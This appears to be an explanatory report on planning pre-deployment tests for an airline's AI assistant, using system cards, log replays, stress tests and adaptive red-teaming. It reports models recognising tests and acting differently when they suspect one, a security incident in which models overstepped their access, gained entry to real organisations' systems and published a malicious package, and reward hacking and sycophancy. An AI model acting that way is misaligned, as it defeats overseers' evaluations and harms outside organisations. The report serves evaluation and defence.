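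Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a further reason for doubt. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from six groups of tests and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name often revealed that a transcript came from a test.

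These figures show that the tests are recognisable, but not that a model noticed it was being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, so the model probably had little reason to suspect a test. Their difficulty and narrow coverage better explain why they forecast poorly.

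Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little difference in behaviour when models said they were being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

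Awareness of testing can also bias a result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), on UK AISI's security incident in July, explains that a model may behave better than it would in use if it recognises an alignment test, but worse if it merely thinks its surroundings are simulated, because it then expects no real harm. A tester therefore can't correct a card's figure by always raising it.

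Some developers now report how recognisable their tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out what the user was attempting. A comparison like this makes a good score more believable.

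The airline's tester can also make tests harder for the model to recognise. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent and ran them in its test software, to separate the effect of an artificial task from that of an artificial environment. The airline could run real passengers' questions in the test copy, with personal details changed. If the model suspects a test only in the test copy, the tester should look there for clues such as a booking under the name "Test Passenger".

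### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI says that its simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. To find such a rare failure, the developer or tester has to use a stress test, which deliberately creates the situation in which it might occur.

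For the airline, one such failure would be giving a passenger someone else's passport number. Suppose this would happen once in ten years and cost £500,000, an average of £50,000 a year. Wrong baggage allowances might happen 300 times a year and cost £40 each, or £12,000 a year. It would then make sense to test for the leak first, even though the tester might never find one in the logs. The tester could give the assistant access to two dummy passenger records and, posing as one passenger, ask for the other's record in several hundred different ways.

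A stress test can also help estimate a failure rate if the tester knows how common the tested conversations are in use. If passport details come up in one conversation in 1,000, and the assistant leaks them in 2 of 500 replays of such conversations, the estimate is four leaks per million conversations. An ordinary random sample would include, on average, one leak per 250,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately skewing the sample in this way, then correcting for the skew, as a future extension of their method.

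Old conversations are of limited help when the assistant gains a new power. If the airline lets it issue refunds directly for the first time, the logs won't contain any examples of passengers reacting to that. Of the two methods, only stress tests can cover those reactions until real use begins.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Other companies don't have OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI's researchers also tried the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three newer models. The results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data.

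The averages include some poor forecasts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ran a similar analysis with five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that the paper linked to agents, including lying about tools. WildChat contains few conversations with tool use, and about two-thirds of the paper's sample had at most two user messages.

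Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for the categories other than disallowed content. The increase was modest overall, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

If the airline's assistant is already in use, its logs are a better source than WildChat because they contain its own passengers' questions. Before launch, the airline can simulate customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. Nubank replaced any tool that could change an account with a stand-in, so the tests could not show how the real systems behind those tools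 would respond. The bank uses simulation to choose between versions but still relies on live results for deployment decisions.

### Independent evidence

No outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison of a card's results with rates in real traffic. Most of the independent evidence is about whether test scores can miss failures in use, and it suggests they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

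A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a test in which models judge whether an agent has acted safely. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have outranked five of the 21 models on the main score. The researchers also tried to measure how well safety scores predict results on other data, but had too little data for a firm answer.

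Companies themselves seem to rely on evidence other than published evaluations. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), benchmark developers working in industry described internal evaluations that draw on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and contrasted these with fixed, published benchmarks.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers some support for using model cards. Researchers searched nearly half a million cards for risks and compared those risks with harms in the AI Incident Database. The types of risk developers tend to name, such as model limitations, safety problems and bias, accounted for more than half of the recorded harms. But a category as broad as "model limitations" could include almost any wrong answer, and the comparison doesn't show that a particular model's card predicted that model's failures. The database also includes only harms that somebody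 reported, so it would miss most cases in which a passenger was told the wrong baggage allowance.

### A card and a later incident

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 allow a more specific check. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure.

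In the Mythos 5 system card, published on 9 June, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes engaged in "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". The incident happened in a pre-release test, so it may have come before the card. But Anthropic didn't find it until 24 July, so that statement could not have been based on it.

The card was a fairly good guide to which failures would occur. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed the incidents on recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which meant interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It had described milder forms of both in earlier cards. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. A tester relying only on the July account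 would have focused on the faulty environment and paid less attention to the model's behaviour.

The card was misleading about which model would behave worse. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's overall alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. When it later simulated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Anthropic has reservations about these figures because the simulation software actively tried to provoke misbehaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was fake.

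The card was little help in predicting how often failures would occur or how severe they would be. "Sometimes" could mean one run in ten or one in 100,000, and Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Even correctly forecasting that the behaviour would occur is weak evidence, because "reckless" covers a wide range of behaviour and this check started from a known incident. A fairer study would list every weakness in a set of cards, then count how many led to incidents and how many incidents involved unlisted weaknesses. It would also have to wait long enough for incidents to come to light. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.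 An early version of the model had been involved in a similar incident during a January test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement was still accurate because the test was not public use, but a lack of known incidents can partly reflect how hard people have looked for them.

Anthropic had named the behaviour but had never tested the situation that brought out its worst form, a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The airline's tester can take the word "reckless" from the card and test for it in a situation from the airline's own business, such as a passenger who has to reach Lisbon tonight for a funeral when every flight is full. The tester can then check whether the assistant admits that it can't help, invents a seat or cancels somebody else's booking.

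## Dividing a testing budget between listed and unlisted weaknesses

The airline's tester has picked five weaknesses from the system card and written a test idea for each. With help from the customer-service staff, the tester has also written down 20 kinds of failure that no report mentions, such as wrong baggage allowances and false refund promises. There is time for 12 tests, so 13 of the 25 ideas will have to wait.

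The tester can choose between them by turning the premises into probabilities. The numbers here are invented, and a real tester would have to guess them. Suppose each listed weakness has a 90% chance of being real (premises 1 and 3). If it is real, it has a 70% chance of carrying over to the airline's version of the model, and then a 60% chance of surviving the airline's prompt, tools and filters (premise 4). The chance that the assistant has the weakness is:

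0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

Suppose also that each unlisted failure has a 10% chance of being present.

| | Number | Chance that each is present | Expected number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 5 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Unlisted | 20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

A listed weakness is almost four times as likely to be present as an unlisted one, so on these numbers premise 2 holds and the tester should start with the listed ones. But about half of the assistant's weaknesses are unlisted, and the tester won't find those by testing the listed ones more thoroughly.

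### What would change the order

The tester can check how much the order depends on each guess by changing that guess alone until a listed and an unlisted weakness are equally likely to be present.

| Number | Starting value | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed weakness is real | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Chance that it carries over to the version | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Chance that it survives the configuration | 0.60 | 0.16 |
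| Chance that an unlisted weakness is present | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Any one of the first three numbers would have to fall a long way on its own, but smaller drops in all three would be enough, since 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.35 is just under 0.10. All three could drop this way if a finding about refusals came from a small test of an older version and the airline ran a fine-tuned copy. For a weakness that Anthropic found in Mythos, an airline using Fable could set the second number close to 1, since the two models have the same weights.

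The unlisted failures won't all be equally likely either. The tester sees a 30% chance that the model fails with insistent passengers, so the refund test is nearly as likely to find a failure as a test of a listed weakness.

More unlisted categories would mean a larger share of the expected weaknesses are not on the list, but wouldn't change which test comes first. With 40 unlisted categories instead of 20, that share would be about two-thirds.

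### How many conversations each test deserves

Suppose a weakness, when present, makes the assistant fail in 2% of the relevant conversations. The tester then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure in 50 conversations, 87% in 100, and 95% in 150. The first 50 conversations add 64 percentage points to that chance, the next 50 add 23, and the last 50 add 8.

Conversations without a failure also lower the chance that the weakness exists. For a listed weakness, that chance falls from 38% to 18% after 50 such conversations, and to about 7% after 100. This is lower than the 10% chance for an unlisted category that nobody has tested, so the tester should move on at that point.

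If the tester can mark 850 conversations in the two weeks, there are several ways to spend them:

| Plan | Weaknesses the tester can expect to find |
|---|---|
| 170 conversations on each of the five listed weaknesses | 1.83 |
| 100 on each listed weakness and 50 on each of seven unlisted ones | 2.08 |
| About 71 on each of the same twelve | 1.97 |
| About 71 on each of twelve unlisted ones | 0.91 |

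The differences between the first three plans are smaller than the uncertainty in the invented numbers. Ignoring the list is clearly worse. Even the best plan misses about 1.8 of the expected 3.9 weaknesses, most of them in the 13 categories without a test.

Some tests need far fewer conversations. If the assistant looked for a way round a barrier as often as Astra did (19% of runs), ten conversations would have an 88% chance of showing this at least once.

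### Exposure and cost

So far, every weakness has counted the same. To bring in premise 5, the tester can extend the earlier formula for the rate in use:

expected yearly cost = chance present × conversations with the situation × failure rate × cost per failure

Suppose that 1,000 conversations a year give the assistant a reason to look for a way round the fare rules, and that each failure costs £60. With a 38% chance of being present and a 2% failure rate, this listed weakness has an expected cost of about £450 a year. Suppose also that baggage allowances, an unlisted weakness, come up in 15,000 conversations a year and that each wrong answer costs £40. Even with a 10% chance of being present, and the same 2% failure rate, this weakness has an expected cost of £1,200 a year, so it should be tested first.

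If failure rates are equal, an unlisted category ranks above a listed one when its number of conversations multiplied by its cost per failure is more than 3.8 times the listed category's. The airline's own records are the best source for both figures. A rare disaster, such as the passport leak, may deserve a place among the twelve regardless of the formula's result, because nobody can estimate its probability well.

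### A plan for the two weeks

1. **Check the listed weaknesses.** The tester runs 50 conversations for each of the five in a test copy of the assistant, with its real prompt, tools and filters. This takes 250 conversations.
2. **Explore outside the list.** The tester spends 350 conversations on seven further tests. Six cover the unlisted failures with the highest expected cost. The seventh is a random sample of recent passengers' questions, which may turn up a failure that nobody thought of.
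3. **Follow the results.** The last 250 conversations depend on what has happened so far. A listed weakness with no failures gets another 50. If a weakness has produced a failure, the tester writes new conversations to estimate how often it happens.
4. **Repeat after each model update.** The tester reruns all twelve tests, including those the old version passed, because of negative flips. A new card may also add to the list, and the tester should replace some of the unlisted categories with ones that have never had a test.

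The tester should set aside the 350 exploratory conversations in advance. Otherwise, testing a listed weakness that produces interesting failures on the second day could easily take up the rest of the fortnight.

### Letting early results choose later tests

Software can do the reallocation in step 3 after every test. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes a test, the target model answers and another model judges the answer. The system covers 12 categories of risk and often chooses the next one by *Thompson sampling*. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from this distribution of plausible failure rates:

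Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

It then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the airline had two categories, one with 3 failures in 50 conversations and one with none in 50. The system would still pick the category with no failures for its next test about 6% of the time, so it wouldn't stop testing that category entirely.

In one run of 99 tests, the system first tested each of the 12 categories once and found no failures. The first failure came in test 13, and 58 of the remaining 87 tests went to the two weakest categories. A tester who stopped after the first round would have missed the weaknesses in both.

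Zhang and colleagues compared this with replaying a fixed set of prompts, and the adaptive system found more failures in every model for which they had both results. On Kimi K2.6, replay produced failures in at most 5.5% of tests, while the adaptive system's rate ranged from 8% to 77%. The adaptive system also rewrites the prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing categories well. They report no confidence intervals and warn that the rates don't estimate how often the models fail in real use.

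The wide range came mostly from the model that wrote the tests, which accounted for 74% of the variation, compared with 6% for the judge. An airline that automates its testing should therefore try more than one test writer. Predicting which writer will do better is hard. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used forecasts to choose between a cheap model writing many questions and an expensive one writing few. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often.

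*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study closer to the airline's situation, used ordinary, non-adversarial questions to test assistants that answer questions about meetings. A search that learned from earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning. The study covered only English transcripts and OpenAI models.

Adaptive methods can also help find failures that appear only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranked prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts, using their wording and their relationship to other prompts. Retesting the top 10% uncovered 25.4% of the hidden failures in a Qwen model and 18.7% in a Gemma model, compared with 10% for random selection. If the assistant gives in to a passenger who mentions a funeral, then among the conversations that produced no failures, the tester should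 rerun those about illness before those about seat selection.

Automatically written tests need checking because they can have faulty answer keys too. The search in *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses only questions with verifiable answers. Questions about fare rules meet this requirement because the airline can look up the answers.

A method that concentrates on weak spots will also make the assistant look worse than it is. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, cautions that adaptively chosen questions may no longer represent the full set. *Active testing* instead aims to estimate a model's overall performance from a few well-chosen answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the computation this takes for large models, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared methods that used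 only 70 labelled answers. The latter paper also lists checking successive releases as a use, so the airline could try active testing in step 4 to see whether an update had changed the overall failure rate.

### Knowing when to stop exploring

The tester can also use the random sample of passengers' questions to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose the tester marks 200 of them and finds four kinds of failure that each occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure is 4 / 200, or 2%. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have missed, and *STADS* (2018) applied it to finding bugs in software.

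A tester who recalculates the estimated chance of a new kind of failure every day, and stops once it looks low enough, will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The researchers tried it on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 labelled sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheap automated labeller, with careful checks on a sample, cut the careful labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

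An airline assistant might need fewer test conversations than a coding agent because its job is narrower and it probably has fewer ways to fail. But 850 are still unlikely to be enough for a strong guarantee, especially since the bound holds only for random samples of real use, or for samples that the tester can correct for differences from real use. After launch, the airline could keep marking a random sample of conversations each week and pool the results until the model or the configuration changes.

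### Whether starting from published reports helps

No published study appears to have measured how much testers gain by starting from a model's published reports. Generative Red Team 2 had no comparison group, and the adaptive methods above start from general prompts or risk categories.

The closest experiment, in *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario to bring out a behaviour in another, and judges score the result from 1 to 10. In some runs, the testing model received transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. The experiment covered three behaviours in coding tasks, with up to four pairs of models and about 20 runs per combination.

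The transcripts helped with *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The transcripts had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Slater and colleagues then gave the testing model only the benchmark's abstract, which describes the test but contains no transcripts of the target. This produced most of the gain.

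This suggests that a clear description of a situation that causes failures can be more useful than a record of how one model failed. If so, the tester could get good ideas from a rival developer's card. But the follow-up was exploratory, and the effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers framed the behaviour differently. Also, an airline worried about insistent passengers would care more about sycophancy.

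Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, tested whether other models' failures can guide a small testing budget. He grouped benchmark questions by which of 17 models failed them, then used the groups to choose questions for an eighteenth model. With 50 questions, the resulting ranking of that model's weaknesses correlated at 0.81 with its true ranking, compared with 0.34 for random questions. But with 25 questions the method was hardly better than random choice (0.33 against 0.31), and with 100 a simple spread across benchmarks did slightly better than the method. Saban works for Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools, and nobody seems to have repeated the study. The method also needs question-by-question results, which system cards rarely include.

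### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes companies that deploy AI systems in the intended audience. The guide covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, so the airline could use it to design the Portuguese comparison. NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but considers them useful for organisations short of time or expertise.

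A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to the tester's problem because it describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. An airline that followed it would start from what the assistant must do for passengers, so it would consider baggage and refunds before reading anything about the model.

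NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has also issued guidance on automated evaluations. The guidance doesn't cover adversarial testing, testing agents or interpreting results, and the airline's tester has to do at least the last two.

### Objections to starting with the list

The developer may already have fixed the weaknesses it published, especially if the card is older than the model, as with the early toxicity classifier whose developers had reduced its bias by version 5. A fix is less likely if the airline runs the same dated version that the card describes, because fixes usually come in later versions. The tester can allow for fixes by lowering the estimated chance that a published result carries over. Reducing it from 70% to 30% leaves each listed weakness with a 16% chance of being present, still above the 10% for an unlisted one. Safeguards added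 later are harder to allow for. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), earlier results gave a good order for testing a model, but adding a safeguard made that order much less reliable. Running fifty conversations in the real configuration is a fairly easy way to check whether the listed weaknesses are still present.

Another objection is that a tester who has read about workarounds and false claims may find it hard to think of anything else. Slater and colleagues may have seen something similar when they gave the testing model a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic. Reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The researchers had suggested beforehand that such material could lock the tester into one setting, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the fall. The airline can reduce the risk by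 asking a colleague who hasn't read the card to write the unlisted categories. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works, but it takes only an afternoon.

The most serious objection is that the airline may treat a pass on the listed tests as proof that the assistant is safe. Suppose 100 test conversations reveal none of the five listed weaknesses. On the invented numbers, the expected number of weaknesses falls from 3.9 to about 2.4, and nearly all of the remainder is in the 20 unlisted categories. The tester's report should therefore name the untested categories next to the test results. A manager who reads only "passed all five published weaknesses" might launch the assistant the next day, but would probably ask for another morning of testing after also reading "baggage allowances: not tested".
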